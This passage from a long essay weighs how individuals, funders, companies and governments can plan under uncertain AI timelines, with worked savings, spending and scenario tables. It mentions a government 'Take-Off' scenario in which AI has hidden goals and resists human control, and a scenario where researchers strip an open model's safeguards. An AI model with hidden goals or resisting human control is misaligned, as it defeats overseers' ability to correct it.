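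Similar evidence comes from *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The paper estimated the exposure of 1,784 listed companies to agents from how closely their share prices followed agent use, then examined 34.8 million job advertisements. After Anthropic released a much more capable coding agent in September 2025, companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 4.7% lower growth in advertised jobs over six months. The effect was clear for non-senior jobs but statistically insignificant for senior ones. Advertised wages did not fall.

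Share prices are an indirect measure of exposure, and a company can advertise fewer jobs without employing fewer people. Still, the two studies use very different data, and both find that the harm falls on people starting their careers. This lowers the value of investing unless the student also gains experience, because the degree may lead to a weaker market for first jobs. 冷眸 adds that AI is taking over the searches, first drafts and spreadsheets that used to help beginners develop judgement. A student who does some of that work unaided before checking it against AI may learn more.

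The evidence is more reassuring for the accountant, at least for now. But retraining has a drawback, because it turns an experienced worker into a beginner. An accountant who becomes a junior programmer would join the group that the evidence shows employers have been hiring less.

### Whether to retrain

Todd expects four kinds of skill to gain value: those that are hard to automate completely, those that make AI more productive, those whose output people would buy much more of if it were cheaper, and those that other people can't learn quickly. Waiting tables in an expensive restaurant is hard to automate, but many people could learn to do it. Electricians who work on data centres in Virginia have already had large pay rises, because training more of them takes time.

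Economists don't all agree about the last kind. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model in which workers who complement AI gain, those it can replace earn less, and the ratio between their wages depends only on how productive AI is. In that model, the number of workers in each group doesn't affect the ratio, so newcomers would not erode the premium. The example of the electricians suggests that shortages do affect wages, at least for a few years.

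Broad labels such as "health care" are a poor guide. Todd lists health care among the things society could use much more of, but Borri and colleagues found that advertised jobs fell most in the health industry, by 7.5%. Their category includes makers of drugs and equipment, so the fall is weak evidence about jobs for nurses. The tasks in a particular job are a better guide. In the same study, the number of advertisements that expected applicants to use AI tools barely fell, while the rest fell by about 5%.

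Any retraining also has to pay for itself before transformative AI arrives or the accountant retires, whichever comes first. Suppose a two-year course to become an electrician costs the accountant $60,000 in fees and lost pay, then brings in $20,000 a year more than accounting would have. It breaks even after three years of use. A six-month evening course in auditing AI-prepared accounts costs $3,000 and adds $3,000 a year, so it breaks even after one year. The table gives the expected years of use before that deadline.

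| Option | Years needed | 80/10/10 | Example forecast | 10/15/75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month evening course | 1 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Two-year retraining | 3 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 12.6 |

The evening course is worth taking under all three forecasts. The longer retraining isn't worth it under 80/10/10, although the table somewhat understates its value, because robots might take several more years to replace electricians. Quitting is also harder to undo than taking an evening course, since the accountant may struggle to return to accounting when firms are hiring less.

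Todd doubts that a student who could go into consulting should become a plumber instead, because consulting still pays much more and the gap could take a long time to close. He suggests looking for the parts of office work that depend on social skills, management or messy problems. But he thinks the case for a trade is stronger than it used to be for someone who was already undecided between a trade and university.

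### Three views on saving

*How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024) argues that short timelines are a reason to save more, because savings would protect people if AI caused wages to collapse, and some investments might do very well in an AI boom. Labour would earn a smaller share of income and the owners of chips, robots and companies a larger one, so people who had no capital by then might never get another chance to acquire any.

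The opposite view is that saving matters less, because in many futures with transformative AI, people will be either very rich or dead. Even very unequal growth could end poverty. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad after that wealth had doubled 16 times, they could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* adds that people would run short of time before they ran short of things to buy, and that governments might change the rules so that capital counted for less.

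A third approach is to accept that transformative AI may be close but make private plans mainly for the worlds in which AI changes less. Whether the accountant paid into a pension in 2027 matters a great deal if AI turns out to be about as important as the internet, but hardly at all if everyone becomes rich or everyone dies. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* applies similar reasoning to emergencies. Preparation is useless if everyone dies and unnecessary if life continues as normal, so it helps only in cases between the two, such as a cyberattack or a pandemic. The post recommends spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on it.

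The disagreement is easier to see with a simple rule of thumb, which is to save the normal amount multiplied by the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived by retirement. For the accountant, that probability is 17% under the example forecast, so a normal $10,000 a year becomes $1,700. It becomes $700 under 80/10/10 and $5,200 under 10/15/75.

The rule assumes that savings become worthless as soon as transformative AI arrives. If they would instead be half as useful, on average, as in an ordinary retirement, the three amounts become $5,900, $5,300 and $7,600. If they would be just as useful, the accountant should save the full $10,000 whatever the forecast. People who argue about retirement saving therefore disagree less about when transformative AI will arrive than about how useful money will be afterwards, which forecasts of dates can't settle.

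The two possible mistakes are also unequal. Saving too much means some years of smaller pleasures, while saving too little could mean decades of poverty. If saving too little is nine times as bad, saving is worthwhile when the chance of needing the money is above 10%. The 17% chance of no transformative AI by 2046 is enough on its own. Under 80/10/10, that chance is only 7%, but the accountant would need to add just a few percentage points for futures in which AI has arrived and people still live on their savings.

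### What economists expect for saving and interest rates

The standard theory supports saving less. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or extinction. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) explains that saving matters less if the future holds complete abundance or if nobody will exist. Interest rates then have to be higher to persuade people to save.

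*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents a model in which AI takes over all human labour when it arrives, and each household gets a share of the AI's earnings in proportion to its wealth at that moment. Households therefore compete to be richer than one another. This competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. Households save around 80% of output, whereas without the competition saving falls below zero for the first 5 to 12 years. Because all households save equally, none of them gains a larger share.

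Maresca calls the 80% figure extreme, and it depends on the assumption that wealth on a single date determines who benefits from AI. In a later discussion of the paper *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, Maresca adds that if transformative AI never comes, the extra capital from households that saved too much would still raise consumption in the long run.

In a second model by Maresca, interest rates fall instead. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%, while the extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Blockworks explains that workers who live on their wages and can't invest in risky assets save much more, which pushes the safe rate down.

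Bond markets have so far behaved more like the second model. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that coincided with Metaculus forecasts for AGI moving earlier. Investors might have been expecting slower growth in consumption, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. Other possible explanations are that AI gains went to wealthy people who save a lot, or made government debt look safer. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which explanation is right.

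With respectable models predicting both 16% and nearly 0%, a household has little basis for betting on the direction of interest rates.

Shares in AI companies are a more direct hedge for workers, because they might rise in a future where wages fall. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this with an event that raises total consumption by half but cuts a typical household's by a quarter. If the chance of such an event is 1%, AI shares in the model cost roughly twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares do. AI agents wrote all of the paper except the preface, where Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, points out that one proposition on a separate question is wrong as stated. The hedge can only be partial, because the public can't buy the large share of equity held by founders and early investors. AI shares may also be expensive already, even after the fall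 in chip shares in late 2026.

### Debt, pensions and the accountant's plan

Todd also suggested in 2024 that long-term debt at a fixed rate could be profitable during an AI boom. A $300,000 mortgage over 30 years at 6% costs about $1,800 a month. If rates later rose to 12%, a new borrower would pay about $3,090, almost $1,300 a month more than an accountant who had borrowed at 6%. But the fixed rate doesn't protect against falling wages, and the accountant would still owe $1,800 a month after losing the job. Borrowing to buy AI shares is riskier still, because a stall could cut the value of the shares while the whole debt remained.

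The accountant may not be able to use pension savings for many years, but employer contributions can outweigh this disadvantage. If the employer matches each dollar, contributing makes sense as long as a dollar in the pension is at least half as useful as a dollar outside it.

| Decision | When it pays off | What can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for six months of expenses | As soon as income stops | Everything |
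| Pension contributions up to the employer's match | From about 2046 | Future contributions, but usually not past ones |
| A broad share fund with some AI companies | After several years, with large swings | Everything, though perhaps at a loss |
| A larger fixed-rate mortgage | Only if interest rates rise | Little, without selling the home |

The accountant could build up cash first, since slower hiring means that anyone who loses a job may need longer to find another. After that, the accountant could contribute enough to get the full employer match, add savings that stay accessible, and take the evening course. The accountant would keep the existing mortgage but not enlarge it, and would quit to retrain only if the job was already in danger.

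Under this plan, the accountant loses little if AI stalls and has some capital and spare time if AI moves quickly. The plan does badly if savings become worthless within three years, because the accountant would have been happier spending the money. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* recommends writing down in advance what to do if AGI arrives, but warns against taking drastic steps, such as cashing out all one's savings, because of a prediction that may be wrong.

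### Costs that the sums leave out

None of these calculations includes health. The sprint worth 20 units might require a year of 70-hour weeks, and a student who burns out in the first spring would get neither the 20 units nor a good degree. Delaying medical treatment can also be a mistake. Under the example forecast, someone who puts off a knee operation because AI may soon produce a better treatment has a 25% chance of still waiting for transformative AI at the end of 2034. Even if it arrives sooner, a new treatment may need years of trials.

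Families limit which options are realistic. A three-month fellowship in another city may be impossible for a parent whose partner can't move. People can also delay having children for only so long, and a 35-year-old who waits until the end of 2034 for the future of AI to become clear will be about 43. In the post on preparing for disasters, the author leans towards having children despite the risk from AI but wants to think more before deciding. Expected value seems a poor tool for this choice, since most people don't want children for a payoff that would be worth less if transformative AI came sooner.

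Stress can push people towards action or away from it. Todd told 80,000 Hours that he feels less stressed when he has worked out what he can do and is doing his best. Others may do better to choose a reasonable plan and leave it alone for a few months than to spend another year checking forecasts every week. People who are exhausted or isolated are less able to learn quickly and change direction, and that ability will probably become more valuable as AI progress speeds up.

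Separate decisions can all depend on the same forecast. An employee of an AI company might hold most of their savings in its shares, rent an expensive flat near its office and know few people outside the industry. Each choice may look sensible alone, but if AI progress stalled, the employee could lose the job, the savings and the flat within months. That employee should probably hold fewer AI shares than the accountant, even though the employee is more confident that AI will succeed.

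## Planning for funders, companies and governments

An organisation can prepare for several timelines at once more easily than one person can. A student has to choose between leaving university and finishing a degree, but a foundation can pay one team to prepare for transformative AI by 2029 and another to train people who will do their best work in 2040. Ord recommends this kind of specialisation for a whole community, but a single organisation can also do it within its own budget.

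Fixed budget cycles make organisations slower to change course. Suppose a ministry sets its budget every three years, most recently in December 2026. Under the example forecast, transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving before the next budget, compared with 21% if the ministry budgeted yearly. A ministry that can't change the cycle can still leave some money unallocated and agree in advance who may release it.

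Organisations also have to justify their choices to boards, shareholders or voters, who may ask why they spent money on a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary. The answer will be more convincing if the organisation wrote down its probabilities and reasons beforehand.

### How fast a funder should spend

Imagine a foundation with $100 million whose grants do good only if it makes them before transformative AI arrives. Each doubling of a year's grants adds the same amount of good. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the chances that transformative AI has not arrived by the start of each year, the best plan sets aside money for each year in proportion to that chance. The share for the first year is:

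S₁/(S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + …)

S₁ is 1, and under the example forecast the sum is 12.7, so the foundation should spend about 8% of its money in 2027. The share is 17% under the 80/10/10 variant and 3% under the 10/15/75 variant. Investment returns don't affect the first-year share in this model. Higher returns make saving more rewarding, but they also let the foundation save less and still have enough for later years, and the two effects cancel out.

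Published models give a similar range. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate at the time was at most 3%. But *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a model in which the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even on an aggressive timeline. It cautions that the model isn't correct, and that short timelines are only "maybe" a reason to spend faster.

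The choice of schedule may matter less than this disagreement suggests. Cook and Corlouer found that the best schedule was usually only 5% to 15% better than spending just the interest. Choosing better grants could easily make a larger difference.

Spending too slowly is probably a more harmful mistake for a funder than spending too quickly. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, considers a funder that is nearly certain of medium timelines, then becomes convinced of short ones and changes its schedule. In Cook's best-guess model, this change makes the funder's spending 40% more valuable, while the opposite correction makes it 20% more valuable.

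### Splitting $100 million across the scenarios

The 8% first-year share doesn't account for leverage. If a grant made before 2030 does three times as much good as a later one, which is close to Multiplier's rough guess, the share under the example forecast rises to 17%. The foundation would then spend $17 million in 2027, $14 million in 2028 and $11 million in 2029, ignoring interest.

The next constraint is how much early work the field can absorb. A ten-person research group that suddenly receives enough money for 50 people will spend much of the first year recruiting. Suppose there are enough good projects aimed at early arrival to use $10 million a year. The budget could look like this:

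| Use | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Work for arrival by the end of 2029, such as security and monitoring | $30 million | $10 million a year from 2027 to 2029 |
| Slow work for the two later scenarios that has to start now, such as new organisations and support for students | $12 million | Mostly 2027 and 2028 |
| Reserve for work on the later scenarios that can wait | $58 million | From 2030, or after a clear warning |

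Early arrival has a probability of 50% but gets only 30% of the money, because the foundation could not spend more on it effectively. Forethought also suggests detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques, which look most valuable on short timelines.

There is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives before the foundation starts to use the reserve. A warning might help. Cook and Corlouer's model allows for a "fire alarm" shortly before AGI arrives, after which the funder knows the date and wants to spend everything it has left. But in this example, the field would already be using all the money it could absorb. The alarm would be much more useful if the foundation had already paid some groups to plan how they would expand within weeks and approved the grants to fund that expansion.

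Funders in other fields face a similar problem. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* recommends that they discount slow projects for the chance that AGI arrives first, and perhaps look for projects that work quickly. A health charity might compare mosquito nets that protect children this year with research that would benefit patients in ten years. Under the example forecast, the research keeps only 24% of its expected value if transformative AI would make it worthless.

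### When the money disappears just as it is needed

A foundation whose donors made their fortunes in AI may hold most of its reserve in AI shares. Those shares would probably do well if AI advances quickly and badly if it stalls, which is when the foundation would have the most years of work left to fund. The table compares AI shares with a broad mix of investments, using invented returns.

| | By the end of 2029 | 2030–34 | Later | Average |
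|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 25% | 25% | |
| $58 million in AI shares becomes | $174 million | $87 million | $23 million | $115 million |
| $58 million in a broad mix becomes | $70 million | $70 million | $70 million | $70 million |

The broad mix gives the foundation more money it can use on average, even though AI shares have a much higher expected return. The reserve is for the two later scenarios, and in the first one the foundation has no good way to spend it. If money left over after an early arrival counts as zero, the average is about $28 million for AI shares and $35 million for the broad mix.

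The conclusion would be different if early work could absorb unlimited money. AI shares would then pay out most in the scenario where each grant does the most good, which is a reason to hold some. A foundation therefore needs to estimate how much money early work could absorb before it decides what to invest in.

AI shares can also fall when AI progress shows no sign of stalling. In November 2026, they fell on the same day that METR reported faster AI progress. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) linked the fall to voters' rejection of data centres two days earlier. A foundation that holds AI shares could lose much of its money just as the early arrival of transformative AI became more likely. Selling some of the shares now would reduce that risk, and donors who have only promised money could transfer it before shares fall again.

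### How a one-year error could ruin a company

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained to Patel why a company that expects powerful AI soon might still not buy all the computing power it can get. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion. If that growth continued, it would reach $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so the company had to decide that far ahead how much computing power to reserve.

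Amodei imagined reserving $1 trillion of computing power per year, starting at the end of 2027. That would be a $5 trillion commitment over five years, more than Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together had committed by October 2026. If revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could prevent bankruptcy. The following figures apply his growth rates.

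| What happens to growth | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against a $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year, as before | $1 trillion | None |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Patel objected that a company that expected a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years should want as much computing power as possible. If customers were slow to adopt the AI, the company could use it for its own research, and a competitor might buy the computing power instead. Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first. He had a hunch that the technology would arrive in one or two years, but was less sure how long the trillions in revenue would take to follow. He said it could be one or two years, or even five, though he was sceptical of five.

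The right milestone for this decision is revenue, and AI ability is only a step towards it. Patel thought that Amodei's caution would also suit someone who expected trillions of dollars of value only in ten years. It would, but that doesn't show that Amodei's stated timeline is insincere, because a person with a short median timeline can still refuse a bet that would destroy the company if the date slipped by a year.

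Amodei's simplified account of the industry also shows why companies are tempted to buy more computing power. In this account, $50 billion of computing power for serving customers supports $150 billion of revenue. A company therefore loses $2 of profit for each dollar of computing power it lacks, and wastes at most $1 for each dollar of computing power it doesn't need. By the rule for unequal errors, a company that cared only about average profit would buy enough to have a 67% chance of meeting all demand. It might buy even more, since it can use spare chips for research. But the rule applies only if the company survives its mistakes, so the company should first work out how large a shortfall it could survive.

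Anthropic soon made the opposite mistake, planning for too little growth. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. If that rate was compounded, revenue and usage roughly tripled in three months, while the plan allowed for less than a doubling. Anthropic ran short of computing power and turned to a rival, Elon Musk, for a data centre. The mistake was expensive and embarrassing, but the company could survive it.

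### Who bears the risk of a late arrival

The largest technology companies can survive a delay more easily because they have other businesses, but they have still taken on a lot of timing risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, divides their commitments into $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other orders. Alphabet alone had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier.

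A company can limit the risk by paying for flexibility. 凤凰网's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026; roughly, "The cost of the AI arms race is underestimated") summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that includes Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Meta agreed to rent it for four years from 2029, with options to extend the lease to up to 20 years. The example forecast gives a 67% chance that transformative AI will have arrived by the first renewal, at the start of 2033, so Meta should know much more by then about how much computing power it needs.

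But Meta also promised to cover bondholders' losses if it leaves the building before the full 20 years are up, so it would still bear some of the cost of leaving early. Investors who look only at the length of the first lease would underestimate the risk.

Other contracts move the risk between companies. Nebius builds data centres and rents out their computing power. According to The Information, one of its deals requires Meta to buy any capacity that Nebius can't sell to others. Nebius can borrow more easily because lenders trust Meta to pay. If demand arrives two years late, Meta would have to pay for the idle chips in the meantime under this deal.

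The guarantee did not protect Nebius's shareholders in autumn 2026. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that shares in Nebius and its competitor CoreWeave had lost at least half their value since 6 October. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. On 5 November CoreWeave's shares fell 12%, while Alphabet's fell only 2%. The article also cites an estimate by the bank UBS that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the new data-centre capacity expected in the United States in 2028. A company that waits until 2028 to avoid buying too early might therefore find less capacity available.

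### An ordinary firm

Most firms use AI but don't build it, and their largest decisions concern staff, customers and software. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) offers these firms four scenarios to 2030, based on how AI advances and how workforce skills change. A firm can also start planning with its next few contracts.

Suppose an insurance broker can rent its claims software for three years at $100,000 a year, or for one year at a time at $120,000. If AI makes the software obsolete, the broker can stop paying at the next renewal under the yearly contract, but has to pay for all three years under the three-year contract. The yearly contract has the lower expected cost if the chance that the software becomes obsolete is above about 18% a year.

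If AI is as likely to replace the program as it is to transform civilisation under the example forecast, about 21% a year, three years of yearly contracts cost $291,000 on average, slightly less than the $300,000 for the long contract. They cost $231,000 under 80/10/10 weights and $348,000 under 10/15/75. AI could easily replace one program long before it transforms civilisation, so the true chance is probably higher, which would make yearly contracts cheaper on average than these figures. The yearly contract should also let the broker export its data, because leaving is difficult without them.

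The broker should be more careful about stopping junior hiring. It can cancel software in a year, but the experienced staff it will need in 2033 have to start learning soon. If it usually hires ten trainees a year, it might hire six and teach them to check AI's work as well as to handle claims themselves. The broker would then still have people to promote if progress stalls, though it would have a few trainees too many if AI advances quickly.

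Contracts with customers can carry the opposite risk. A broker that charges by the hour earns less when AI speeds up its work, while one with fixed prices keeps the savings until the contract ends. Customers will notice this and may ask for lower prices or a right to renegotiate. A one-year fixed price is a reasonable compromise when neither side knows how fast costs will fall.

### How governments build and use scenarios

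The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five possible futures to test policies against. For the first version, in 2023, the Office worked with more than 70 experts and chose five important uncertainties, such as AI's capabilities and how widely people use it. Combining two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty gave 32 scenarios. The team removed the implausible or contradictory ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

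The June 2026 update treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty and rates each one from 1 to 5. The five scenarios fall into three groups:

- In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows, and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030.
- In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks.
- In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, but it has hidden goals and resists human control.

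Scenarios within a group differ on other uncertainties. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are nearly as good as the best private ones in Open Frontier but further behind in Slow Burn. AI mostly helps workers in Augmented Growth and mostly replaces them in Transformation Economy. AI companies' valuations fall in 2028 in both slow scenarios, and this combination of slow progress and falling valuations would hurt a foundation with a reserve in AI shares.

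The Office recommends three exercises. In a stress test, officials work out how a policy would perform in each scenario. In backcasting, they describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In the third exercise, they introduce shocks, such as the failure of a safety check that everyone relied on. The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see what changes.

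The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, takes a narrower approach. Its *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) presents four scenarios, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress, based on experts' views and a trial version of the OECD's own indicators of AI capability. The scenarios are meant as a baseline for analysing AI's later effects, so a government that cares mainly about jobs or security has to work out those effects itself.

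After eliminating contradictory futures with the method described earlier, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) ended with five scenarios for policymakers. CFG's *The future of AI* arranges them by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or many compete. Each scenario has two endings. In Plateau, the scenario in which progress stalls, a company makes a last attempt in 2027 to break through with a training run five times larger than any before it. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and society slowly learns to make good use of existing systems. In the other, the run succeeds, and a competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download. A group of researchers then breaks that model's safeguards, and hackers use the uncensored versions for a wave of attacks.

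The fork is a useful reminder that a plan for a stall has to allow for progress to resume. But parts of the main story are already wrong. In Plateau, a lack of data and investment has halted most progress by late 2026, when METR's measurements showed rapid improvement. Readers can still learn from how one event leads to another, but the dates need to change.

The British scenarios are also becoming outdated quickly. In the middle group, by 2030 AI can complete software tasks that take an experienced person a month or longer. At METR's November 2026 pace, AI would succeed at such tasks half the time by September 2027. It might still struggle with messier work, but an official who expects this ability only in the late 2020s could be years too late.

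These sets share sources, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sets would be. The British Office and CFG both used data from Epoch AI. CFG also drew on the International AI Safety Report, whose writing team contributed to the OECD's work.

### Why official scenarios often have no probabilities

The Government Office for Science excluded estimates of how likely its scenarios are from the scope of its work. It describes AI's future as deeply uncertain, meaning that more data and calculations can't settle what will happen. Its scenarios also overlap, since the future could combine parts of several or move from one to another. Probabilities for overlapping scenarios would not need to add up to 100%, and many readers would misinterpret them.

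Leaving out probabilities also avoids some predictable problems. If a government gave Take-Off a 10% chance, newspapers would mostly report that figure and ministers might spend the meeting disputing it. If it called Augmented Growth the most likely scenario, many departments would plan only for that. Without probabilities, a team has to consider an unwelcome scenario long enough to find out what would go wrong.

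But people who get no weights often assign their own without noticing. Five scenarios of equal length look equally likely, which would mean a 40% chance that progress slows and a 20% chance of Take-Off. The example forecast gives transformative AI a 50% chance by the end of 2029. Take-Off and transformative AI are different milestones, but if that forecast is right, a department that treated the scenarios as equally likely would probably prepare too little for fast progress.

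Choosing which scenarios to use is another way of assigning weights. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high AI capability and tested its plans only against Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the important question for the health service is how Britain uses advanced AI, not whether it will exist. That choice makes sense for an exercise about advanced AI, but if it were the department's only exercise, it would give no weight to a slowdown and leave out scenarios where hospitals still need staff that AI was expected to replace.

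The Office also seems too pessimistic about data. METR's November report showed that more evidence can change the odds a good deal, even though it can't remove the uncertainty. Without any odds, a department can't decide whether a precaution is worth £10 million or £1 billion. One solution is to keep the published scenarios free of numbers and calculate a break-even probability for each precaution. Officials then only need to agree whether the true probability is above or below it.

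### Testing one policy

Suppose a government plans to retrain 100,000 displaced office workers a year, giving each a 12-month course and a living allowance. The table below uses the British scenarios' descriptions of 2030, but the judgements about the scheme are illustrative.

| Scenario | What happens to jobs | How the scheme performs |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Losses mostly affect junior staff in fields such as software and accountancy, and few new roles appear | It has too many places, and many graduates take lower pay |
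| Open Frontier | Technology, finance and professional services lay off many people, who generally find worse-paid work | The places fill, but a temporary wage top-up might help more than a course |
| Augmented Growth | Unemployment stays stable and many new roles appear in running and checking AI | It works well if courses keep up with employers' needs |
| Transformation Economy | Unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of displaced workers find new jobs | Applicants overwhelm it while income-tax revenue falls |
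| Take-Off | Unemployment is higher still, although the economy grows rapidly | Most courses for office work are useless, but people still need the allowance |

The scheme as designed works well in only one of the five scenarios. Its fixed size is a problem in three, and it offers the wrong type of help in at least two. Making it larger would increase waste in Slow Burn without solving the problem in Take-Off, where there are too few office jobs to train people for.

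Some changes would help in every scenario. Officials could approve courses for six months instead of several years, and teach more skills that depend on physical presence or personal contact. They could also pay the allowance whether or not someone takes a course, so that people don't have to study for jobs that no longer exist.

The government might also build a payment system that could expand tenfold within weeks. Suppose this costs £50 million now and would prevent £1 billion of hardship in either Transformation Economy or Take-Off. The system is worth building if the combined probability of those two scenarios is above 5%. Even the slow 10/15/75 variant gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2029, which is probably enough.

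The government can then test the improved design against a shock. For example, if it used an AI system to process claims, it might lose access during a dispute with the country that controls the system. In Transformation Economy, access to the best AI sometimes depends on political alignment. Millions of people could be relying on the payments, so it would be sensible to keep a simpler, slower way to pay them. The government also needs a source of money other than income tax, because income tax revenue falls in the scenario where the cost of the payments rises sharply.

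### What a written plan should contain

A useful plan can be only a few pages long. It should begin with the milestone, the scenario weights and the main assumptions, so that later readers can tell whether a decision that turned out badly was unreasonable or just unlucky. The excerpt below is from a plan for the retraining scheme.

| Action | Type | Owner | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve courses for six months at a time | Good in every scenario | Head of training | July 2027 |
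| Build a payment system that can expand tenfold | Hedge against sudden job losses | Head of payments | October 2027, after a live test |
| Train 5,000 people to check AI's work | Bet on Augmented Growth | Head of employer relations | January 2028 |

An organisation should start immediately on actions that are good in every scenario, because further arguments about timelines won't change whether they are worth taking. A hedge costs money in most scenarios but prevents a large loss in at least one, so the plan should record that loss and how probable it must be for the hedge to break even. A bet is worthwhile mainly in one scenario, so it needs a maximum budget and a condition for ending it. For example, a government that trains people to check AI's work might end the programme if fewer than half of the first graduates find jobs doing it.

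Each action needs one named owner with the authority to spend its budget and to stop it. A committee can choose the weights, but it may take months to meet and agree when something changes. Reviews should fall shortly before the organisation sets its budget, so that it can act on what it learns. The plan should also name any events that would bring a review forward. Someone other than the owner should lead each review, because people who have hired a team for a project will usually find reasons to continue it.

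## When and how to revise the plan

Anyone who writes a plan in January 2027 will see important new evidence within months. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts by a year or more twice in 2026. Anyone who bases a plan on such a forecast needs a way to revise the plan when the forecast changes this much.

### One group's forecasts over a year

In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder (AC) was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. By April 2026 these medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that the time horizon METR measures was growing faster than they had thought, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the 80%-reliability time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one.

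Cutting that requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the new pace. By simple extrapolation, perhaps a third of his change came from a new judgement about what an AC requires.

In August the group changed much of its method but moved its dates only slightly earlier. The largest change came in November and concerned a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

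| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | Median late 2029 | Median early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Median mid-2028 | Median mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | 50% before 2029 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo's median for SAR moved earlier by at least a year in less than three months. Reading the table as if it were about one event would understate this change, because SAR is the harder milestone.

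### What METR found in November

Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest reason for their change. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

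Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. This figure follows from METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of a twofold acceleration, measured on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave this speed-up less than a 4% chance. If a rival model had given it a 20% chance, that model's credibility relative to theirs would now be at least five times what it was before.

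The group kept its model but discarded the simulated histories that didn't match METR's estimate. When it also required the histories to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predictions became slower, because the two figures together implied less rapid growth than the November figure alone. Filtering like this is a sensible way to learn from a surprise, but it can't fix a model with the wrong structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

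Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and other material. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

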